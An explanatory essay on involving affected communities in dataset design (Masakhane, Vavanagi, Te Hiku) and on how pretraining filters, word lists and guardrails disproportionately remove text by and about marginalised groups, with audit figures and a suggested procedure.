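Suppose a city's housing office wants software to answer its phones, and hires a company to record 500 hours of the local dialect so that the software can process callers' speech. The company decides to build the dataset, and what it is for, before contacting any dialect speakers. It then asks them only whether they will be recorded. If someone had asked the tenants earlier, they might have said that they and the clerks understand each other well, and that the problem is a two-hour queue. Hiring two more clerks might fix that without any recordings.

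Sharing decisions with affected communities matters most when dataset builders are deciding what to build, because they make every later choice after committing to create the dataset. Participatory design is the main tradition of involving people in decisions about technology that affects them.

### From trade unions to product teams

Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, trace participatory design to Scandinavian researchers in the 1970s and 1980s. As employers brought new technology into workplaces, the researchers helped workers learn enough about it for their unions to negotiate over its use. They called the goal "workplace democracy", which included giving workers more control over wages and who did which task.

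American corporations took up participatory design in the same decades, but they did so to make better office products at lower cost. The people who used the products could tell designers what was wrong with them. Customers sometimes benefited, but the users who had helped did not necessarily gain anything, especially not power.

The Scandinavian workers could bargain because they had unions. A forum user whose posts end up in a training set has nothing comparable, so she will have a say only if the builder or the law gives her one. Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of citizen participation ranks arrangements by how much power they give participants. She warned that participation without power lets those in charge claim to have considered everyone while only some people benefit. Birhane and colleagues cite a colonial precedent from the 1920s, when Britain governed African territories through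 local chiefs and used their involvement to make its rule look legitimate.

### Which decisions participants control

*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People participate as workers, often without knowing it, when they label images, write Wikipedia articles that are later used to train a model, or solve the puzzles that websites use to check that a visitor is human. They have no control over decisions about the resulting dataset. In a consultation, designers ask for people's views over a short period, but participants don't decide what happens afterwards. Sloane and colleagues note that when cities require workshops before approving a building project, the workshops can end up being held for show.

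Participation as justice means a long-term, mutually beneficial partnership in which designers work with people, not just for them. Sloane and colleagues doubt that a company can manage this while it needs products that spread cheaply to new markets. A project manager also can't tell from the word "justice" who gets to choose the dataset's purpose.

Olewale, Merx and Vylomova (2026), in *Vavanagi*, offer a more practical scale for language projects. They ask who started the project, who shapes its goals and methods, who runs it from day to day, and who owns and controls the data. Their answers place a project on one of five levels:

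| Level | What the community decides | What outsiders decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Consulted | Only what advice to give, for example before launch | Everything else |
| 2. Engaged, externally led | What data or feedback to contribute | Plans and daily operations |
| 3. Community-led operations | How to carry out the daily work | The core design |
| 4. Co-shaped design | Much of the goals, methods and outputs | Usually whether to start, and a share of the rest |
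| 5. Community-initiated and governed | Whether to start, what to make, how to make it and who may use the data | Nothing, unless the community invites them |

Olewale and colleagues rate six earlier projects on small languages, putting two at level 2, one at level 3 and three at level 4.

A single level works only if control over all four matters grows together, which it may not. For example, a community might start and run a project while a university stores the recordings on its own server, under its own terms. A builder would learn more by answering the four questions separately.

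The top level is not always the right one either. A collection of Hula sentences mainly concerns Hula speakers, but a hate-speech dataset affects the people the posts attack, the people whose posts a platform may remove, and the moderators who have to read them. If any one of these groups owned the dataset outright, the others would have no say.

### What projects allow in practice

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* analyzes 80 papers from computing conferences that described designing an AI system with participatory methods, and draws on interviews with 12 of their authors. All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface. Only eight let them help set the system's scope and purpose, and only eight let them influence the model, for instance by discussing which features it should use. None let them rule out using AI. Project leaders chose most of the participants in 74 projects,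 and just three kept community members involved from beginning to end. Of the 68 projects that collected people's preferences through methods such as surveys, interviews and role play, 57 did so only once.

The zero is less damning than it looks, because a team that participants had talked out of using AI would probably have had no AI design to publish and so would not have appeared in the review. But this does not explain why so few of the published projects let participants discuss the purpose. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) cites a second study of academic projects with similar findings and adds that researchers have hardly studied commercial practice.

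*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a newer survey, mapped 131 participatory AI projects and found participation in defining the problem in 85, in data collection in 37 and in model training in 16. These counts seem more encouraging than those in the earlier review, but comparing the two cannot show whether practice has improved, because Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, which would exclude many of the 80 in the earlier review.

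In the interviews, researchers blamed deadlines, funding and company targets. "When I say participatory, I mean two hours," one of them admitted, but argued that this was better than nothing. Several projects used substitutes for the people affected. Teachers stood in for children, tech employees spoke for their own demographic groups, and some teams trained models to vote as participants would. In one project that used such models, participants first wanted resources near their own homes but began to weigh poverty and income as they compared options, so a model trained on their first answers would not have reflected the change.

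The reviewers argue that participation is not always better than none. A token consultation can use up people's time, reinforce existing hierarchies and take the place of something better.

### Saying no

In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days for a project by Te Hiku, a Māori media company. Markl, Hall-Lew and Lai (2024) recount in *Language Technologies as if People Mattered* that Te Hiku then turned down requests to sell or license the recordings to outside developers. It trained its own speech recogniser and used it to transcribe its radio archive. Birhane and colleagues treat Te Hiku's refusal as a form of participation, since the speakers were deciding who would shape the future of their language.

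Markl and colleagues also show that a refusal alone can achieve little. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper on more than a thousand hours of Māori speech, apparently taken from the web and probably not from Te Hiku's collection. A community can withhold its own recordings but cannot stop others from gathering different ones, and a builder's promise to respect a refusal binds only that builder.

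Te Hiku built a dataset but refused to share it. Cases where a community refused to have a dataset built are harder to find, since papers are rarely written about datasets that don't exist. *Towards Designing for Resilience* (2026) offers some evidence about what makes such a refusal difficult. The researchers introduced an AI business-planning tool at a small-business centre, and chose not to emphasise AI when they presented the workshops. One participant objected to AI on political, environmental and creative grounds and had never opened ChatGPT. The researchers later recognised that saying so little about AI at the outset might have made it harder for people like her to know what they were agreeing to.

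In *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism*, Gautam (2024) argues that participants should always consider alternatives that do not use AI. Otherwise they can only discuss how to make the proposed system work. For the housing office, this would mean estimating what the two extra clerks would cost before anyone designs a recording session.

Participants' approval also has limits. Birhane and colleagues warn that participation run by a private company cannot replace democratic law-making, especially where the state will use force. If the housing office planned to use callers' recordings as evidence in evictions, a tenants' panel could approve the plan, but that would not settle whether the office should have that power.

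### Masakhane: many languages, open to anyone

Masakhane is a network of volunteers who work on language technology for African languages. It began in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning school. *Masakhane* (2020), an early paper from the network, describes the network's aims as building a community of African researchers, producing data and tools, and learning how to run research across a continent.

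*Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) describes a translation project that over 400 people from at least 20 countries joined within a year. Participants needed no qualifications and had no fixed roles, so someone who came because she wanted teaching materials in her language could learn to train a translation model. Members voted on meeting agendas, and 33 of them contributed translation models for whichever language pairs they cared about.

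The result was 46 benchmarks, each with a published model and score, mostly for translation from English into African languages. Members also started their own collections. One member in Namibia held sessions where Damara speakers gathered phrases about traditional clothing, songs and prayers. Nigerian members translated their own religious stories and undergraduate theses into Yoruba and Igbo.

Involving speakers also exposed a problem with the scores. Most of the models were trained on JW300, a collection of translated Jehovah's Witness texts, and the test sentences came from the same collection. The usual measure, BLEU, rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how closely its wording matches a reference version. On these tests the Igbo model scored 35 and the Yoruba model 39. Eleven volunteers then corrected 707 translations of other material in ten days, including a survey about COVID-19.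 Measured against the corrected versions of the survey, the Yoruba output scored 86 and the Igbo output 12.

Nekoto and colleagues attribute the gap to Igbo's many dialects. The model mixed them, and the evaluator had to choose one. Some of the gap may instead reflect how strict each volunteer was, since only Hausa had two people correcting the output independently. Even so, nobody could have predicted such a gap from the original scores. The Igbo evaluators also had no suitable keyboard for typing accents and had to discuss whether to borrow foreign words for terms such as "data".

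Masakhane shared decisions widely among people who spoke the languages, including by voting on agendas, but it had not obtained permission to use JW300 from the people who owned the texts. A later case study, also titled *Masakhane*, describes a 2023 legal audit by CIPIT, a centre for intellectual property and technology in Nairobi, which found that the Jehovah's Witnesses' website prohibited text and data mining. Masakhane's organisers asked for permission, and the owners refused. CIPIT's *"AI for Good" Case 1* records that the network then stopped using JW300 and turned to data generated by communities.

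Birhane and colleagues admire how much control Masakhane gave its members, but worry that companies could take the results. A company with enough data and computing power can use openly shared datasets to improve its products, keep the profits and come to be seen as the authority on African languages. Adjovi, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) give that worry some support in *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data*. They report that developers train large language models on datasets such as MasakhaNER, while the linguistic knowledge in those models remains available only through commercial services. This overstates the restriction, since some developers publish models that anyone can download, but publishing a model does not give the speakers who supplied its data any say over the model.

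### Vavanagi: one language, one community

About 10,000 people speak Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea's Central Province. Some of them belong to a WhatsApp community with groups for canoe racing, church, history and language. Members of the language group were discussing a long-running Bible translation and wondered whether AI could speed it up. They first needed a collection of Hula sentences, so a member with technical experience, though not in web development, built a website called Vavanagi using AI coding tools. The technical costs were under 20 US dollars.

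An administrator loads English sentences, members translate them, and the four people who already ran the WhatsApp group approve the translations or send them back with comments. Members in the villages do most of the translating and earn 0.10 kina (about two US cents) per sentence from a prize pool funded by other members, many of them in cities. Seventy-seven translators had produced more than 12,000 sentence pairs by early 2026, the first 2,000 of them in two weeks.

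Olewale and colleagues place Vavanagi at level 5 and call it the first community-led project of its kind for a language this small. They are rating their own project, since Olewale belongs to the Hula community and the other two work at the University of Melbourne. But their account of who started it, runs it and holds the data supports the rating.

Even under community control, the dataset is limited in what it can express. Translators respond to English sentences, so a Hula concept with no English equivalent will usually enter the dataset only by accident. Translators have asked to enter several Hula versions of one English sentence, and the team hopes to add oral histories, place names and songs. The four reviewers approved 91% of sentences at the first attempt, which may mean that speakers agree on what good Hula is or that the reviewers were too busy to check carefully. Elders who know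 the language best are often less used to writing it, so a planned version will let them speak their answers for younger members to transcribe. The translation model that prompted the project hasn't been built yet either.

Masakhane reached dozens of languages because anyone could join and choose one. But this openness also meant that nobody could refuse on behalf of, say, all Damara speakers. Vavanagi started from a community that already had recognised organisers, which made a collective decision possible. However, the members of a WhatsApp group made that decision, and presumably some Hula speakers do not own a phone and could not take part.

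### A procedure for builders

Few projects will begin as Vavanagi did, with a community that wants a dataset and builds it. More often, a company or university has an idea and must decide whom to ask about it. The housing office can serve as an example.

The company should begin by listing everyone the dataset could affect, including people who will never operate the system. *RelAItionship Building* (2025), a review of recruitment in participatory AI, lists 24 papers that involved "decision users", who act on a system's output, but only 14 that involved "decision subjects", the people the system helps make decisions about. In a housing office, the clerks and their managers are easier to invite than the tenants. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) adds people who influence AI systems indirectly, often just by being online. For this dataset, these might include local radio presenters whose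 broadcasts the company plans to copy. Táíwò's critique of elite capture is a reason to involve other tenants besides the chair of the tenants' association.

The company then needs to pay these people for their time, and pay them the same amount if they decide against the project. If it pays them only once recording starts, they have a financial reason to say yes. The budget should cover meetings, childcare and interpreters as well as the recordings. It should also cover independent advice, because people cannot judge a proposal well if only the company has explained it to them.

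Before recording begins, everyone should agree in writing who decides what. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026), which draws on a three-year collaboration with community groups in Montréal, recommends giving participants authority at defined "gates". Responses to documented harm or misuse could include pausing, revising or shutting down the system. *The urban right to AI* (2026) would give participants more authority where a system could do more damage. For a speech dataset, sensible gates would come before collection, before labelling and before release. The right to stop is most effective before release, since nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded.

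The agreement should state the purpose, the likely users and the role of AI clearly enough for someone to object, and it should allow time for discussion. *Terms of Care* (2026), a study of data governance by disability communities, found that a ready-made list of options leaves too little room to work out conditions that fit a particular community. The study also calls for ways to report misuse and request takedowns, which matter when a problem appears after release.

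Finally, the company has to return with results while participants can still change them. It might play tenants some of the software's mistakes, show them which callers it misunderstands, and ask again whether to go ahead. Mushkani proposes a useful minimum for the written record of participation: the stage at which people took part, the groups involved, the decisions they influenced, and how their input became a decision. The housing office's entry might read, "Tenants rejected the use of recordings in disputes, and we removed it from the contract on 4 March."

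### Signs that participation has failed

The agenda is probably fixed if the invitation already specifies the product, the launch date and the number of hours to record, or if participants only choose between options that someone else wrote. Birhane and colleagues discuss the Data Card Playbook, a set of activities for documenting datasets with a wider range of people. They think it can improve documentation, but observe that participants get set roles and tasks, with little room to question what the data is for. A well-documented image dataset could still be used to train a system that targets refugees.

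A missing record can also suggest that participants had little influence. A company may publish photographs of its workshops and a list of partners, yet be unable to name a decision that changed as a result. Even if participants agreed with the plan, the company should have a record of the alternatives they considered, including not building the dataset, and of when they could have chosen one.

Consulting the same few people is harder to recognise, because they may be thoughtful, popular and easy to work with. The company can compare attendance lists across projects and ask who introduced each newcomer. If every introduction traces back to one charity director, the company has consulted that director's network. Staff who "represent" a group because they grew up in it are an even weaker substitute, because they also depend on the company for their salaries.

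### Burden, disagreement and scarcity

Much of the work of participation goes unpaid. In *Building Better*, Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad (2024) surveyed 81 people who work on language technology for languages with limited data. More than 67% said that at least one project had failed to credit them properly, for example with pay or authorship. Some junior researchers had joined community projects because someone told them it would look good on their CVs, and some respondents complained of being offered company merchandise for months of work. People with grievances may have been more likely to answer, so the percentage may not hold for the whole field. But the responses show that calling a project participatory does not prevent what Berenstain calls epistemic exploitation.

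Ousidhoum and colleagues recommend legally binding contracts and a discussion of authorship before work begins. They would let annotators earn co-authorship by helping to design the study, analyse errors or explain examples. Co-authorship is fairer than a line in the acknowledgements, but it is worth little to someone outside academia who needs money.

A community can also disagree about whether to build anything. Older speakers might want a record of their language before it changes, while younger ones might worry that companies will use recordings to imitate their voices. A majority vote could leave the people most at risk with no protection, and *The urban right to AI* warns against combining people's views in ways that erase harms to minorities. But if everyone had a veto over the whole project, one person could block something that hundreds badly want. A reasonable compromise is to let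 anyone withhold their own material, give groups that face serious harm a veto over the uses that would harm them, and decide the rest by majority vote.

The hardest constraint may be a shortage of qualified speakers. Marivate (2026), in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, argues that developers can now produce language models much faster than these speakers can check them. Judging whether a generated answer is fluent, accurate, safe and culturally appropriate takes far more than literacy, and for many languages very few people can do it. One of the broadest benchmarks for African languages covers 64 of more than 2,000. Asking the same experts to join every advisory group and label the data will wear them out.

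The obvious ways around the shortage also have problems. Large volunteer campaigns lose people to fatigue, and may attract more emigrants and well-connected speakers than people who live where the language is spoken. Using one language model to grade another fails when the grading model is also weak in the language. Item response theory is more promising. It uses existing answers to estimate each test question's difficulty and how well the question separates good models from bad ones, so experts can concentrate on the most informative questions. But the method needs an initial set of human judgements, which the smallest languages lack.

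Marivate, who also co-wrote the 2020 Masakhane study, worries that researchers will find all this so daunting that they avoid such languages. That would leave speakers with no tools, or with tools made by less scrupulous people. He advises building one carefully checked, community-owned dataset for a specific local need instead of scraping millions of words to appear on a leaderboard, though he offers this as a practitioner's reflection, not a tested finding. If a language has only four reviewers, as on Vavanagi, the dataset should be no larger than those four can check.

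## Choosing sources and filtering text

A project that needs ten thousand sentences can ask people to write them, but a large language model needs far more text than anyone could commission. Its builders usually start with Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages, or with collections that editors have already checked, and then delete much of the text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found eight approaches to keeping out harmful text. The builders of BERT, an early model, used the simplest approach, which was to take text from two sources they trusted, Wikipedia and a collection of books, without filtering it.

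Trusted sources still appeal to builders. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a Dutch collection that consists mostly of curated and moderated material, because sources like Reddit and Common Crawl can contain many discriminatory and outdated opinions. The reason is sensible, but builders who rely on curated material inherit other people's decisions about what was worth publishing.

### Wikipedia as neutral fact

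Engineers often try to reduce a model's false statements by connecting it to a store of facts. The usual choices are Wikipedia and its companion database Wikidata, a knowledge graph that stores facts as three-part statements such as "Dante, born in, Florence". Google researchers who turned Wikidata into training text wrote that knowledge graphs are "factual in nature" because the information usually comes from trusted sources and editors remove what is incorrect. Kraft and Soulier object in *Knowledge-Enhanced Language Models Are Not Bias-Proof* (2024) that this ignores who the editors are. In a 2023 survey, 13% of active editors on Wikimedia projects were women and 82% had some education beyond secondary school. In 2018, more than half lived in Western Europe.

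Wikipedia editors are more likely to undo contributions by women, especially if the women are new to the site, and people from marginalised groups have to meet a higher standard of notability to get an article. The founders of Equalpedia, a German project, raised public money to write Wikipedia articles about women and LGBT people. Other editors fought their changes until the founders gave up and started a separate encyclopedia. Kraft and Soulier describe this as testimonial injustice that leads to hermeneutical injustice, because dismissing some contributors leaves gaps in a resource that everyone uses.

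Only about 20% of the people in Wikidata are women. Today's editors caused at most part of this gap, since for centuries women could not hold most of the positions that make people notable. Checking facts will not reveal the gap, because it could exist even if every entry were accurate.

Kraft and Soulier tested whether adding such facts reduces bias by comparing a language model, RoBERTa, with KEPLER and CoLAKE, two versions of it that incorporate Wikidata. One test measured how often a model gives the more stereotypical of two sentences a higher probability. An unbiased model would do so half the time, and all three did so 58% or 59% of the time. Another test asked the models to complete facts about people, such as where they were born. RoBERTa was right 19.4% of the time for men and 12.7% for women, and CoLAKE was right 21.0% and 13.8% of the time. But on a third test, CoLAKE showed much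 less gender stereotyping than RoBERTa. The models are small and old, and the results are mixed. The results undermine the assumption that adding curated facts removes bias, but they don't show that Wikidata makes it worse.

Kraft and Soulier recommend seeking criticism from people outside the group that made a resource and exploring formats that can hold more than one account of the truth. They cite Alison Adam's complaint that Cyc, an older database of common sense, could not store contradictory information and so could represent only one view of the world. A builder can avoid this by recording who makes each claim.

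### Knowledge that nobody has published

People in a fishing village may have known for generations which reef fish become poisonous after a storm, and taught this to their children while fishing. Wikipedia requires published sources, so a villager who adds it to an article has nothing to cite. If an anthropologist writes a book about the village, Wikipedia editors can cite the book, and a dataset built from Wikipedia will credit the knowledge to the anthropologist instead of the villagers.

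Wikipedia's rule that claims need published sources makes sense for its editors, who cannot interview villagers. Without it, anyone could attribute anything to an unnamed elder. But a dataset builder who treats Wikipedia as a record of what people know is using that rule to decide whose knowledge counts.

The wider web has no such rule, but someone still has to write the knowledge down and post it. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* notes that Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but very little presence on the platforms that supply training text, while Icelandic, with about 320,000 speakers, has a disproportionately large presence. It classes 27% of the world's languages as "Invisible Giants", which are strong among their speakers but weak online. The label can overstate how invisible a language is, because the study divides languages at the median, so one with online presence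 just below the median can qualify.

There is some evidence that filters would keep transcribed speech if builders collected it. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran 16 automated filters on texts in African American Language, a variety of English that many black Americans speak. The texts were tweets, hip hop lyrics and transcripts of recorded conversations. Eleven of the filters were more likely to keep the transcripts than the tweets or lyrics. But few such transcripts are available online, so Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may affect the dialect's presence more than filtering does. A builder who wants everyday speech will probably have to pay for recording and transcription, on terms the speakers accept.

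### How filters choose what to delete

The simplest filter deletes every page or sentence that contains a word on a list. Stranisci and Hardmeier tried two lists on Common Crawl. One, from the stock-photo company Shutterstock, mostly matched sexual words such as "porn" and "nude". The other, a version of the slur collection HateBase, most often matched "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white". Filtering on "married to" will delete a lot of harmless text, such as wedding announcements.

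A blocklist of web addresses applies to whole sites. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) handles adult content using a list of about 3.7 million entries that schools use to control internet access. The list includes some social networks because their users can post adult material. Blocking a social network in a classroom does pupils little harm, but deleting it from a corpus removes the writing of everyone who posts there.

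A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have labelled as abusive or harmless. It then scores new text, and the builder deletes whatever scores above a threshold. Classifiers can differ greatly in what they flag. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested profanity-check, which helped clean a corpus called the Pile, on sentences that the classifier for another corpus, Dolma, had flagged. It flagged only 36% of them.

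A quality classifier learns to distinguish text the builder considers good, such as Wikipedia, from a random sample of web pages. It then keeps the pages that most resemble the good text, without checking them for harm. A related method trains a small language model on Wikipedia and deletes pages whose wording the model predicts badly. The two methods can rank pages quite differently even when both use Wikipedia.

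### What the C4 word list removed

C4, short for Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a filtered portion of Common Crawl that Google researchers released in 2020. They deleted every page containing any word on a list that Shutterstock originally made to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined a sample of 100,000 deleted pages and found that only 31% were on largely sexual topics. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

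The blocklist was more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. The researchers read samples of the deleted pages and judged that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive. Several of these concerned same-sex marriage or dating. They judged the rest, a majority in both samples, to be sexual or offensive, which is the kind of content the list was meant to remove.

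The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. These figures depend on a classifier that sorted the pages by dialect, and Deas and colleagues later found that it makes many mistakes. They asked three native speakers to read pages from C4 that it had identified as African American Language. The readers found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages where the classifier was 50% to 60% confident, and in only 23% of those where it was more than 90% confident. Many of the pages without these features were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne, so the 42% partly reflects how often the list removed pages about hip hop.

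The word list probably removed the dialect disproportionately, though perhaps by less than the figures suggest. Measured with a separate tool that detects grammatical features, every feature tested became rarer after filtering. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running", had been the most common feature before filtering but was not afterward. Counting pages would not reveal this change in the remaining text.

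Deas and colleagues also tested newer filters on web pages, and 13 of the 16 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English typical of white Americans. They used the same dialect classifier to choose the pages, so the same doubt applies. Two of the three exceptions were trained on Wikipedia. The artists' names may explain this, since a filter that favours Wikipedia's topics may well favour pages about musicians.

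### Quilters and home inspectors

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied whose writing gets filtered out. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where people say who they are and what they do, so they didn't have to guess anyone's identity from their grammar. They then ran six quality filters and four language detectors on another page from each site.

In one test, researchers deleted the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages. A classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites removed 25% of the pages by quilters. Another, modeled on the filter for OpenAI's GPT-3, removed 33% of those by home inspectors. When the researchers instead kept only the highest-scoring tenth, the second classifier kept 38% of pages by news correspondents. These filters seem to respond to subject matter at least as much as to writing quality. A well-written page about quilting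 can still score low because it doesn't resemble the reference text.

One of the language detectors was 2.4 times as likely to remove English pages associated with Eastern Asia as those associated with Northern Europe. Some of the Eastern Asian pages also contained Chinese, and others used local names that the detectors did not recognise as English.

The filters did not reproduce every social hierarchy, though. Pages linked to less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower, but pages by individuals generally scored higher than pages by organisations, contrary to what Lucy and colleagues expected. They also found no significant relationship between a country's economic output and its scores. An earlier study of school newspapers found that GPT-3's filter favoured wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026)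 still lists this bias among the problems with quality filtering.

Quality filters can keep text flagged as harmful at a higher rate than text overall. Stranisci and Hardmeier's Wikipedia-trained filter kept 85% of all sentences, but more than 90% of those that word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful. For a filter trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, the figures were 55% and 69%. Some of the flagged text may have been worth keeping, since an encyclopedia has good reasons to use the word "slave".

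### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compares filters with guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs during use. If both remove the same material, a group can disappear from both the training data and the chatbot's answers.

The researchers searched 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl for sentences that mentioned a gender, a nationality or a named person. They tested four filters: the Shutterstock and HateBase word lists, the Dolma classifier, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from Reddit communities that had been banned for abuse. They also tested three guardrails, Meta's Llama-Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, the last of which came from academic research. The table gives the percentage of sentences in each group that each system flagged.

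| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| HateBase list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups, particularly transgender people, women and Central Americans, but their figures are less uniform. All three guardrails flagged transgender mentions much more often than cisgender ones. Among the filters, only the Shutterstock list did so, while HateBase and Dolma flagged transgender mentions slightly less often.

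The researchers calculated these percentages only from the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so the 77% figure does not mean that the Shutterstock list would delete 77% of all sentences about transgender people. Rates calculated this way can even rank groups in the wrong order. Suppose a crawl has 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. The filters together flag 100 sentences about the first group, 77 of them because of the Shutterstock list, and 200 about the second, 97 of them because of that list. The audit's method would give rates of 77% and 48.5%, so the first group would seem to fare worse, even though the list removed 7.7% of all the sentences about the first group and 9.7% of those about the second.

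The guardrail figures have the same limitation. Two of the three guardrails agreed moderately with the Shutterstock list, and the transgender sentences in this sample were especially likely to contain words from it. The guardrails may be flagging sentences for the same sexual vocabulary, so they don't provide three independent confirmations.

Stranisci and Hardmeier measured removal as a share of all mentions of named people, and found that the Shutterstock list removed 4.2% for Western women and 2.3% for Western men. For people from formerly colonised countries or minorities, the figures were 3.0% for women and 1.6% for men. The list therefore removed a larger share of mentions for women than for men, but the shares were a few per cent at most. There is no equivalent figure for transgender people.

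The highest rates in the audit were for Central American mentions. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of them, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama-Guard 95.9%, but the Dolma classifier flagged only 8.1% and HateBase 0.2%. Stranisci and colleagues do not explain these rates or say how many sentences there were. A rate of 0.2% requires more than 400 sentences, but those could all come from a few pages. Pornography is one plausible explanation, because websites often sort it by nationality. The audit uses United Nations regions, which put Mexico in Central America, so a few pages listing "Mexican" videos could produce this pattern. The Shutterstock list also flagged 82% of East Asian mentions, which fits the same explanation. Until someone reads the sentences, the result is weak evidence that filters remove ordinary writing about Central America.

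### Would a person have kept it?

Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences. For each one, they said whether they would remove it and what harm could follow from keeping it or from removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters had flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails had flagged.

The 88.5% figure is not the filters' error rate on ordinary web text, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, which made the sample more difficult. The students agreed on 85% of their decisions, with an only moderate kappa of 0.46. Stranisci and colleagues acknowledge that two annotators cannot represent how people from different backgrounds judge harm.

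The most common reason for keeping a sentence, given in 76 cases, was that it contained practical information. For example, the Dolma classifier had flagged a description of how doctors scrape a wart to examine it, and one student worried that removing it would deprive people with the condition of health advice. The most common reason for removing a sentence, given in 41 cases, was that it treated sex workers as commodities.

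Some of the students' decisions are hard to reconcile. They marked an advertisement for webcam performers for removal because it objectified the performers, but kept one for "call girls in Hyderabad" because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. The second reason is unconvincing because an agency probably wrote that advertisement, and keeping it does not give the women a voice.

The whole audit has this problem because it counts mentions of groups, not authors. A transgender woman's post about her garden might not count as a transgender mention, but a hostile newspaper column about her would, even though deleting the column could benefit her.

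### What loose filters keep

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) cites evidence that the amount of hateful content grows as web datasets get larger, and that filters disproportionately remove text by and about minorities. A builder who drops the filter to recover that text will also keep more hateful content, and the model may then repeat prejudiced accounts of the people the builder wanted to include.

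Readers in a study by Deas and colleagues found features of African American Language in some C4 pages, but 51% of those pages did not seem to come from a native speaker. Most of that 51% did not seem to come from a human, and others were companies' posts imitating the dialect to sell things. The readers judged about 29% of the dialect texts inappropriate for a model to generate and about 25% likely to reinforce stereotypes. These percentages are rough because the readers hardly agreed with one another on either question, but both were higher in the version of C4 that was not filtered with the word list. Removing the list would have increased the dialect's share of the corpus but also added more caricatures of it.

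Strict word lists don't keep out prejudice either, because a writer can argue at length that some people are inferior without using a listed word. C4's list removed discussions of same-sex marriage, but Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset* recounts a Washington Post investigation that found white supremacist and anti-trans sites in the dataset.

Dataset builders also have a reason to deliberately keep some abusive text. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite a study in which removing toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity, an ability that is useful for moderating forums. But Lucy and colleagues point out that some authors would be glad to have their pages left out of a training set.

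### A procedure for filtering

The builder should start with a sample of the unfiltered text. She runs each filter separately and then all of them in order, because a page that passes one may fail the next. A group's removal rate is the share of all its pages in the sample that the filtering removed. She should calculate this rate separately for pages by the group and pages about it. A site's "About" page can help identify the author's group, though many people don't mention their race, gender or sexuality there. If she uses a dialect classifier, native speakers should first check a sample of its decisions.

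Suppose a dataset builder is preparing text for a health chatbot and finds that a word list removes 18% of pages that mention gay men but only 3% of pages overall. The gap is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the list is wrong, since pages that mention gay men might contain pornography more often than other pages do.

She then draws 200 of the 9,000 removed pages at random and has people read them. The readers should include gay men, and should see whole pages, because a sentence that looks obscene on its own may come from a clinic's leaflet. If 70 of the 200 are health advice, news or personal stories, the list has probably removed between 2,600 and 3,700 such pages. She should also read some of the pages that the filter kept, to find bigotry that it missed because it was politely worded.

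For each kind of page, she can ask the audit's two questions, what harm keeping it would do and what harm removing it would do. The answers depend on what the dataset is for. A health chatbot needs frank advice about sex, but a spelling corrector doesn't. If keeping a page would mainly harm the group it describes, she should give that group's judgement particular weight.

The best response is usually to change the filter rather than drop it. The dataset builder could stop filtering on the words that cause most of the mistakes, exempt health sites that her readers trust, or delete the offending passage instead of the whole page. If a quality classifier gives quilters' writing low scores, she can add good writing about crafts to its reference text. She can also label toxic text without deleting it, as the developers of Meta's Llama 3 did, and decide later how to use it.

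Dataset builders can also rewrite abusive text, but this is risky. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) tested models trained on detoxified versions of toxic text. One prompt contained the claim that any woman who sleeps with a trans woman is gay and should admit it. GPT-2 XL completed it once with "if necessary" and another time with a remark that admitting it could be a personal matter. Both completions were mildly worded but left the claim unchallenged. A few completions of one prompt are weak evidence, but they illustrate how rewriting can remove the insult and leave the prejudice. Rewriting also attributes to an author words she did not write, which matters if she was quoting abuse to report it.

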